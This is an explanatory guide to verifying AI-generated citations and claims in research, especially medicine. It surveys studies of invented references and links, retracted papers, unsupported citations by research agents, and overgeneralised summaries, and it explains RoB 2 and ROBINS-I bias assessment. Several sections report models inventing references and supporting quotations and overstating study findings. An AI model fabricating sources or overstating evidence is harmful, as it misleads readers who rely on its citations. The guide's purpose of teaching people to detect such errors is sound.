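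Many of the real references contained errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time, but the title, identifier, journal, year and authors were all correct in only 54.6% of Opus 4.6's responses and 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 48.1%. In the usual error, the first author was correct and the others were invented. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the cited papers supported the passages. The passages may also have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 contained an invented reference when published.

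### Links from models that search

Search ought to prevent most of this, because software that has found a page can copy its address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests how well that works. It analyses ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using links from reports on 100 research questions. The ten systems account for only 23,269 of the 53,090 links in that dataset, so the total probably includes links from systems left out of the analysis. The paper also checks 168,021 links that three newer models produced for experts' questions in 32 fields.

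A program tried to open each link. Rao and colleagues called a link "non-resolving" if it returned an error or failed to connect, unless the site had refused access. They then looked up the non-resolving links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a link "stale" if the archive had a copy, meaning that a real page had gone offline, and "hallucinated" if it had none, meaning that the page had probably never existed.

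| System | Links | Non-resolving (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
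| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate links more often than simpler search models (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents. Google's produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had the highest hallucination rate of all ten systems, while OpenAI's had one of the lowest. The results are therefore better evidence about those two products than about agents in general.

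None of the failed links from the four GPT models had an archived copy. The researchers suggest that these models wrote addresses without relying on their search results. That would explain the lack of archived copies, but each model had only about 18 to 35 failed links.

Among the three newer models, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro did not resolve, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine it was 10.8%, ranging from 5.3% for Gemini to 17.4% for Claude. These figures include stale links, so they don't measure how often the models invented links. The researchers took the links from the search data that came with each answer, which may include pages the model never cited.

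A dead link counts as "stale" if the Wayback Machine has a copy of the page and "hallucinated" if it doesn't. A real page that disappeared before it was archived therefore counts as hallucinated, and an invented address can count as stale if it happens to match an archived page. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower than reported because the archive is incomplete and the researchers counted every failed connection as a dead link. When they opened 65 of these failed links in a real browser, about half led to sites that were still running, although many of those sites blocked the visit.

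### Checking links with urlhealth

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a free tool that checks links. It first asks the website for a short response about the page, and requests the page itself if that doesn't work. If the site reports success, the tool labels the link live. If the site returns a 404 error ("page not found"), the tool looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine and labels the link dead if there is one, or likely hallucinated if there isn't. It labels everything else unknown, including refused requests and failed connections.

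The researchers gave the tool to three models answering 435 of the experts' questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. According to the researchers, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their detailed results, however, the final shares of dead and likely hallucinated links add up to 2.4%, 0.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The improvement is large with either set of figures.

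The tool could not classify the remaining links, about 10% of Gemini's and 20% of the other two models'. Many academic publishers block automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from earlier answers in a real browser, 89% led to working sites and 11% were dead. If the same was true of the final answers, another 1 to 2% of all their links were dead but undetected.

The tool helps only if the model uses its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still did not work. A working link shows only that a page opens. When a model replaces a dead link with a working one, the new page may have little to do with the claim.

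### Invented references in published papers

Researchers also use models to write papers, and invented references now appear in the literature that readers rely on for checking. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each reference's title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

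Some real references always fail to match, for example because software misread the title, so Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and counted only the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025, that increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued until December, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

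That number is a projection, and the researchers did not identify each invented reference. They consider it conservative because their matching tolerated small errors in titles. The method can't prove that language models caused the increase, but papers whose wording suggested heavier use of models also had more unmatched references.

Peer review removed few of the invented references. When bioRxiv papers with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. Most affected papers had only a few among many real ones, so a paper can look sound and still contain them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises a separate audit of biomedical papers published in *The Lancet*. The audit found an invented reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026)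 reports that confirmed cases at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 the following year.

This also makes checking harder. Google Scholar can list a work just because other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that lead to no real publication. A reader who finds a title there still needs to open the work itself.

### How to check that a reference exists

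Checking a reference to a journal article takes four steps:

1. **Open the identifier.** Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Many biomedical articles also have a PubMed number.
2. **Compare the title, authors and year.** A working identifier can lead to the wrong paper. When Linardon and colleagues followed the DOIs on 33 of GPT-4o's invented references, 21 opened an unrelated article. Check the whole author list, since models often get only the first name right.
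3. **Search a bibliographic database.** If the identifier fails or the details don't match, search for the exact title in PubMed, Crossref or Google Scholar. If nothing turns up, search by author, then look through the journal issue where the article supposedly appeared.
4. **Look for a retraction notice.** Check the publisher's page and the Retraction Watch database, which lists papers that journals have withdrawn.

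The Wayback Machine may have a copy of an ordinary web page that no longer opens. The lack of a copy doesn't prove that the model invented the page.

Automated checkers can save time on long reference lists, but they raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. The references came from only three documents, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. A flag from one of these tools is a reason to check a reference by hand.

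### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can pass the first three steps, because it is a real article and the reference may be correct. Journals retract published papers when they discover serious problems, such as unreliable data. Models trained on the original paper may keep repeating its findings.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that 82% had not been retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. All the retractions happened well before the models' training data ended. The models would probably do worse on most retracted papers, which have received less public attention. They often explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction. Even when they correctly identified a retraction,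 the reasons they gave were usually wrong.

Models can also cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took conclusions from 93 retracted papers about stem cells and asked models which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, and mentioned a retraction in about half of all 93. Naming the retracted paper was often the correct answer, so the failure was leaving out the warning. DeepSeek-V3 invented references in 82 of its answers.

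In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers, while SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for scientific work, did so for none. In overviews and article lists, the tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning.

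Asking again may not help either. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots that gave different results when researchers repeated the same prompt. However, models rarely call a paper retracted when it isn't. In Thelwall's test, they did so in only about 0.1% of their answers about papers that had not been retracted. A model's report of a retraction is therefore worth following up, but its assurance that there was none is worth very little.

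## Checking that the source supports the claim

A reference can be real, accurate and free of any retraction notice, but still not support the sentence that cites it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. A list of citations often settles only whether the sources exist.

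A source can also be on the right topic without answering the question. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (*Introducing Answered with Evidence*, 2025) collected 2,972 questions from doctors and medical researchers. A language model judged whether the research each search tool found directly answered the question, and whether the tool's answer stuck to that research. System, a commercial tool that searches published studies, met both conditions for 44.6% of the questions. Perplexity did so for 21.3% of the 1,739 questions it received. The researchers work for Atropos Health, whose evidence library scored highest, at 50.1%, so the ranking should be read with some caution.

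### Typical faults in causal claims

The most basic fault is reporting an association as an effect. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give an example in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, from a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. The study's abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o's summary turned this into a causal claim, that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk".

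Sometimes the source itself makes an unsupported causal claim. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts by the strength of their wording, and 31.0% contained a causal claim. A model that repeats one of these conclusions is reporting the paper accurately, so comparing the model's wording with the paper's won't reveal the problem.

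Another fault is stating a result from one group as if it applied to everyone. The Women's Health Initiative trial described earlier tested one combined tablet in women aged 50 to 79, so it does not support a claim about "hormone therapy" in general, which would also cover oestrogen taken alone and women in their forties.

Trials usually have a primary outcome, the main thing they set out to test, and several secondary ones. The more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely it is that one of them improves by chance. A sentence that presents a favourable secondary outcome as the main result hides this risk. Abstracts often encourage the mistake through "spin", wording that overstates a treatment's benefits. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials with no significant effect on the primary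 outcome.

A claim can also give a relative risk without the absolute risk. The claim "Combined hormones raise the rate of heart attack and coronary death by 24%" matches the hormone trial's final estimate, although that estimate was uncertain. The same result amounts to about six extra cases per 10,000 women per year, which sounds much smaller.

Finally, the cited paper may only mention the finding. If a model cites a review article that describes the hormone trial in one sentence, the reader can't check the trial's methods or numbers there. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) calls this a secondary quotation and estimates that it accounts for 5.3% of citations in medical papers.

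People make all of these mistakes too. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations and found that 16.9% misrepresented the source in some way. About half of these errors were serious, such as a claim about a memory disorder that cited papers with no mention of the disorder. The error rate has not fallen since the 1980s.

### Summaries that go further than the study

A model can introduce these faults even when it is given the right text. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on who or what a result covered, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, "The treatment helped these patients" might become "the treatment helps patients" or "doctors should offer the treatment".

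Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly raised the number further, to 87 for DeepSeek and 80 for ChatGPT-4o, though it fell to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

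The researchers also compared summaries by three of the models with those by experts who summarise new studies for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion that the experts' summaries had.

Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted would not mislead anyone. For example, one study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT's summary changed this to "does not significantly increase". They judged only whether conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusions were justified. They tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so the rates for current models may differ.

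Models are also easily swayed by spin. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 abstracts from cancer trials in which the treatment had no significant effect on any primary outcome, but the wording suggested a benefit. The models also read versions that an earlier team had rewritten without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. In the earlier team's study, human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher on average when they read the version with spin. The increase was larger for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin with 97% accuracy when asked directly, yet even the models that were good at this rated treatments higher when the abstract had spin. Suitable prompts can reduce the effect.

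### A test of 14 models as research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the pages that research agents cite support the agents' claims. The six researchers, all at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 models a web search tool and asked each to write reports with in-text citations on questions from two public collections.

A program that didn't use a language model then matched claims to citations. It mapped the structure of each report, found links in several formats (such as footnotes and numbered references) and split the text into sentences. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to any earlier sentences in that passage that had no citation. The program paired each sentence with the page it cited.

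Each pair of a sentence and its cited page could pass or fail on three scores. It passed the link score if the page opened. For the relevance score, a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence. For the fact score, a language model judged whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

| Model | Questions answered with valid citations (%) | Working links (%) | Relevant pages (%) | Supported facts (%) |
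|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
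| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of pairs. A reader who opens a link and sees the right topic therefore still knows little about whether the page supports the claim. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

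The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations. All but Pixtral Large are at the bottom of the table. The paper describes 130 questions, but the success rates are consistent with about 30 questions per model. If that is right, Pixtral Large's other scores come from five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (requests to the search software) for two of the models. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the page supported the facts.

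| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while more than 92% of links still worked and more than 92% of pages were still relevant. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which models mix up facts when combining many sources.

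That may be right, but a report based on two searches probably makes fewer and simpler claims than one based on 150, so the test doesn't show that extra searching makes the same claim less well supported. The test also covers only two models, and the paper doesn't give the number of pairs behind each percentage, so some of the differences between percentages could be due to chance.

### What the scores count as a failure

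A pair fails on the fact score if the page contradicts the claim, lacks the information or leaves the judge uncertain. With a score of 48%, many of the claims in the 52% of pairs that failed could therefore be true but have the wrong citation. The score can also be too high, because the judge could pass a claim that was merely "consistent" with the page.

For the relevance score, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention this limit for the fact score. If it applied there too, the judge would have missed any evidence further down a long article, and a correct citation that relied on that evidence would have failed. The limit might also affect the search experiment, since a model that searches more may cite details from deeper in long documents.

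The way the program paired sentences with sources could also lower the scores. A sentence that draws on two sources, each supporting half of it, could fail twice. An introductory sentence with no citation could fail because the program assigned it the citation at the end of the passage. The researchers checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate the judge, but they don't report how often its decisions matched people's.

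Other tests used different methods and got different results. Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 40% to 80% across public search chatbots and research agents. It excludes the roughly 15% of pages that its software could not read, instead of counting them as failures. Its judge, also a language model, agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) distinguishes claims that a page contradicts from claims for which the page has insufficient information. This is more useful to a reader, although the judge was given a smaller model's summary of each page instead of the full page.

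SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, applies the same idea to medicine. It generates questions like those on medical forums, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and checks every statement against the sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors: GenAI and Erroneous Medical References* describes an early version that tested five models on 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. The automated judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another, which is better evidence for such a judge than the 14-model test provides. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that, in SourceCheckup's results, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

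The exact rate of unsupported citations therefore depends heavily on the method. None of these results would justify accepting a citation without opening it.

### Where the errors enter

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. One searches and extracts text, another writes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026, *Who is the Agent to Blame?*) traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems to find where each error began. They used the systems' own logs to compare each agent's output with the material it had received, so they didn't have to rely on web pages that might later change or fail to open.

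The researchers distinguished four kinds of error. An agent could add something that its material didn't support, rely on material that had no citation, leave out the citation altogether, or give only some of the citations needed. Only the first, which they call hallucination, means the agent made something up.

Cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. It often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it.

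Agents that summarised one document at a time were the most reliable, with errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences for MS-Agent and 14.9% for TrajectoryKit. When AI-Q's search agent summarised all the documents from a search together, 62.0% of its sentences had errors. If the same holds for other systems, a sentence that combines several studies needs more checking than a sentence that describes one.

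Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator original extracts instead of another agent's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On this larger set of questions, 64.5% of sentences were supported before the fixes, and each fix raised that share by about 5 percentage points. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be smaller. A language model again judged whether sentences were supported, and its verdict matched the human one for 76% of 50 sentences.

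### Checking a claim part by part

A reader can do a more careful check than these automated judges by taking the claim apart:

1. **Split the claim into its parts.** These are the population, cause, comparison, outcome, direction and size. A part that the claim leaves out, such as the comparison, is worth noting too.
2. **Find the passage for each part.** Searching the page for a number or the name of the outcome is usually quickest. Check which outcome was primary, and look for absolute numbers as well as relative ones. If the page only mentions the finding and cites another paper, open that paper.
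3. **Compare the causal verbs.** "Increases", "leads to" and "is effective in" are causal. "May increase" is weaker, and "is associated with" or "is linked with" is weaker still. The claim's verb should be no stronger than the source's, and the study's design should justify both.
4. **Mark each part supported, weaker or absent.** "Weaker" means that the source supports only a narrower or more cautious version. If the source contradicts the claim, mark the part absent and note the contradiction.

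A model can help find passages, and some interfaces show them next to the claim. But in the 17-hypothesis study, models often invented supporting quotations, so each quotation needs to be checked by searching the page for its exact words.

Yun and colleagues reproduce the abstract of a 2002 breast cancer trial, with the drug names hidden. Suppose a model cites the trial for this sentence: "Treatment A stops breast cancer from progressing for longer than comparator B, 19 months instead of 11."

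| Part of the claim | What the abstract reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Population: people with breast cancer | 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer that had progressed despite earlier hormonal treatment | Weaker |
| Cause and comparison: treatment A against comparator B | A randomised, double-blind trial of the two treatments | Supported |
| Outcome and direction: longer until the cancer progresses | No clear difference (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14) | Absent |
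| Size: 19 months instead of 11 | 19.0 and 10.8 months, but only among women who responded to treatment | Weaker |

The numbers in the sentence are on the page, so a quick search would seem to confirm it. But they describe how long the treatment kept working in the 17.5% of women who responded, about 70 of the 400. Duration of response was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome was time to progression in all the women, with medians of 5.4 and 3.4 months.

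The verb needs a separate check. "Stops" is causal, and a randomised trial can justify a causal verb. But the abstract describes treatment A as being "as effective as" comparator B at delaying progression, which doesn't support a claim that A was better. Its conclusion is more favourable, with results "slightly favoring treatment A", and a model relying on that line could easily have written the sentence above.

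The abstract does support this version: "Treatment A did not clearly delay progression compared with comparator B in postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormonal treatment. Among the women who responded to treatment, responses lasted longer with treatment A."

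## Judging how strong each study is

A claim can match its source exactly and still be wrong because the study was weak. Systematic reviewers address this by asking the same questions about every study. In medicine, they often use RoB 2 ("RoB" stands for risk of bias) for randomised trials and ROBINS-I for non-randomised studies of treatments. Both tools are closely tied to Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health care.

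### How a reviewer judges a trial

The reviewer starts by choosing a result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains that a RoB 2 judgement applies to one result, not the whole trial, since a trial might measure deaths reliably and pain badly. The reviewer then works through five domains, each covering one way bias can enter.

| Domain | What the reviewer has to find out |
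|---|---|
| Randomisation | Was the order of assignment random, and did it stay hidden from the staff enrolling people? Do the groups differ at the start by more than chance would explain? |
| Departures from the planned treatment | Did participants or carers know who was getting what? Did being in a trial lead anyone to change treatment? Did the researchers analyse people in their original groups? |
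| Missing outcome data | Are there results for nearly everyone? If not, could the gaps depend on how people fared? |
| Measurement of the outcome | Was the method suitable, and the same in both groups? Could knowing the treatment have influenced the measurement? |
| Choice of reported result | Did the researchers follow a plan they had fixed before seeing the data? Could they have picked this result from several? |

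The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". Fixed rules turn these answers into a proposed judgement of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each domain.

The Cochrane (2019) guidance proposes rating a trial at high risk of bias from randomisation if enrolling staff could probably have known the next assignment, even if the order was random. If the paper has no information on this, the guidance proposes "some concerns", or high risk if the groups also look suspiciously different. It describes a 1948 trial in which patients admitted after a heart attack got a new anticoagulant on odd dates and the usual treatment on even dates. The groups should have been about the same size, but 589 patients got the new drug and 442 did not, possibly because doctors were steering patients towards it.

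Departures from the planned treatment are harder to judge, because the reviewer must first decide whether to assess the effect of being assigned a treatment or the effect of actually having it. In an American trial of surgery for slipped discs, only 60% of the patients assigned to surgery had the operation within two years, as did 45% of those assigned to other care. Outcomes did not clearly differ between the assigned groups. Patients who had surgery did better than those who didn't, but the two sets of patients had differed from the start, so this comparison was confounded.

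The same distinction applies to the Women's Health Initiative trial, in which 42% of the hormone group stopped taking their tablets. Women stop taking hormones outside trials too, so under the guidance this would not normally count against the estimated effect of being assigned hormones. But the stopping matters a great deal to a woman who wants to know what will happen if she takes them every day.

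A flaw can also matter for one outcome but not another. The guidance cites research on double blinding, which means keeping both patients and staff unaware of the treatment. In trials whose outcomes depended on someone's opinion, a lack of clear double blinding was associated with a 23% exaggeration of the odds ratio. There was little sign of such exaggeration when the outcome was death.

The overall judgement is at least as severe as the judgement for the worst domain. Higgins and colleagues also say that "some concerns" in several domains can amount to high risk, and that reviewers may override the rules if they give a reason. Reviewers should support their answers with short quotations where possible. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical written justification, which readers can check by comparing a trial's published paper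 with its registered plan. The reviewer noted that the paper left out some planned outcomes, such as nausea, and added others.

### Studies without randomisation

ROBINS-I requires more work before the reviewer opens the study. In the version that Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) present in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, the reviewer first lists the important confounders for the question, then describes a target trial, the imaginary randomised trial that the study comes closest to. Six domains follow: confounding, classification of the treatment, selection of participants, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and choice of the reported result. Readers will also meet the original tool, which had a seventh domain for departures from the intended treatment, as *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* describes.

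Reviewers rate each domain as low, moderate, serious or critical risk, and should generally exclude a result at critical risk from any combined analysis. For confounding, even the best rating includes the words "except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding", because no observational study can rule it out.

The nurses' study of 2000 had problems in the first three of these domains. It left income out of the adjustments (confounding), counted some new users as non-users (classification), and included long-term users in the hormone group (selection). The developers' announcement, *ROBINS-I V2* (2024), lists new questions about immortal time, a related error that can arise when people have to survive for a while before they count as treated. The new version also has fixed rules like those of RoB 2, which should make assessments more reliable, according to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I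 tool to assess risk of bias*.

None of the studies in this section tested how well language models agree with reviewers on ROBINS-I. Agreement may be poor, because a ROBINS-I assessment begins with a list of confounders, and Huntington-Klein and Murray found that models accepted most of the variables they were asked about.

### How often reviewers disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa. It is 0 when two reviewers agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

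With Cochrane's earlier tool for trials, agreement between raters could be little better than chance. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane reviewers' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with those of a separate panel. Kappa for the overall judgement was 0.02. The Cochrane reviewers put 66 trials at high risk and the panel only 31, mostly because the panel called many of the others "unclear". Agreement was much better on whether the order of assignment was random (kappa 0.62), which is closer to a question of fact.

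*Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* reports a similar pattern for trials that appeared in two reviews. The reviews gave the same rating 90.4% of the time for hidden assignment, but only 61.6% of the time for incomplete data.

RoB 2 was meant to help, but results so far are mixed. Minozzi and colleagues found that agreement among experienced reviewers on the overall judgement had a kappa of 0.16. The reviewers in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* did better when they re-rated 40 trials from Cochrane reviews, matching the Cochrane judgement on randomisation for 80% of the trials and on measurement of the outcome for 67.5%. Some published assessments don't follow the tool's instructions. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* cites a check of 208 reviews that claimed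 to use RoB 2. Researchers could not tell whether 34% of them had followed the guidance, in some cases because the reviewers had actually used the older tool.

Disagreement between reviewers limits what we can conclude from a model's score. If a second team of reviewers would match the first on about 70% of judgements, a model that also matches the first team on 70% may be as good as the second team. The other 30% includes both the model's errors and the reviewers' errors, and we can't tell them apart from the score alone.

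### How models do with RoB 2

In an early study, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared RoB 2 judgements by Claude 2, a model from 2023, with Cochrane's and found poor agreement, with a kappa of 0.22. The kappa for experienced people was similarly low at 0.16, though that came from a study of different trials.

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 with the older tool and found that they performed well below experts. One task was to find the sentences in a paper that a reviewer had based their judgement on. Claude 3 Opus found sentences covering 55% of the reviewers' points about selection bias, but only 11% of those about selective reporting. The 11% figure comes from just 35 examples, but a low score is unsurprising because reviewers usually detect selective reporting by comparing the paper with its registered plan, which is a separate document.

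*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It used 626 expert assessments covering 201 trials. Ten models answered the 22 RoB 2 questions for each, and also gave a direct judgement for each domain and overall. The researchers then checked whether the models' judgements matched the experts', and whether they followed from the models' own answers. The table gives both results for the eight models with complete figures. "By the rules" means that the researchers worked out the domain judgement from the model's answers and ignored its direct judgement.

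| Model | Direct judgements matching experts (%) | Judgements by the rules matching experts (%) | Assessments with every step consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 70.8 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2 | 69.1 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 29.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 18.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4 | 66.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
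| Qwen3 32B | 34.9 | 58.4 | 1.4 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98.9% consistency on single steps and its 45.1% consistency over whole assessments. Some RoB 2 questions apply only after a certain answer to an earlier one, and the 98.9% is the share of these questions that the model answered when they applied or skipped when they didn't. It doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

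Most of the drop comes from the domain covering departures from the planned treatment, where Gemini's judgements followed from its own answers only 58% of the time. In the other four domains, they did so 88 to 99% of the time. Multiplying the five rates gives 47%, close to the 46.8% of assessments in which all five domain judgements were consistent with Gemini's answers. Multiplying only the other four rates gives 81%.

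The benchmark may also score that domain incorrectly. In one of its worked examples, Gemini answered that participants and carers knew the treatment, that the trial had caused no departures from it, and that the analysis was appropriate, and it judged the risk low. The researchers count this as an error and say the correct judgement is "some concerns", but the Cochrane guidance gives "low" for exactly those answers. If they scored the whole benchmark this way, the 45% is too low. But the example may be an isolated mistake, because for seven of the eight models, judgements made by the rules matched the experts' better than direct judgements did in this domain.

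In another example, Gemini rated four domains as "some concerns" and the overall risk as high. This was counted as an error, although the official guidance allows it. Human reviewers may override the rules too, so perfect consistency isn't quite the right target.

When compared with experts' judgements, applying the rules to a model's answers never did worse overall than asking the model for its own judgement. It helped the weaker models a lot, but GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained almost nothing. So it makes sense to have a model answer the individual questions, then combine the answers using a published table or a few lines of code.

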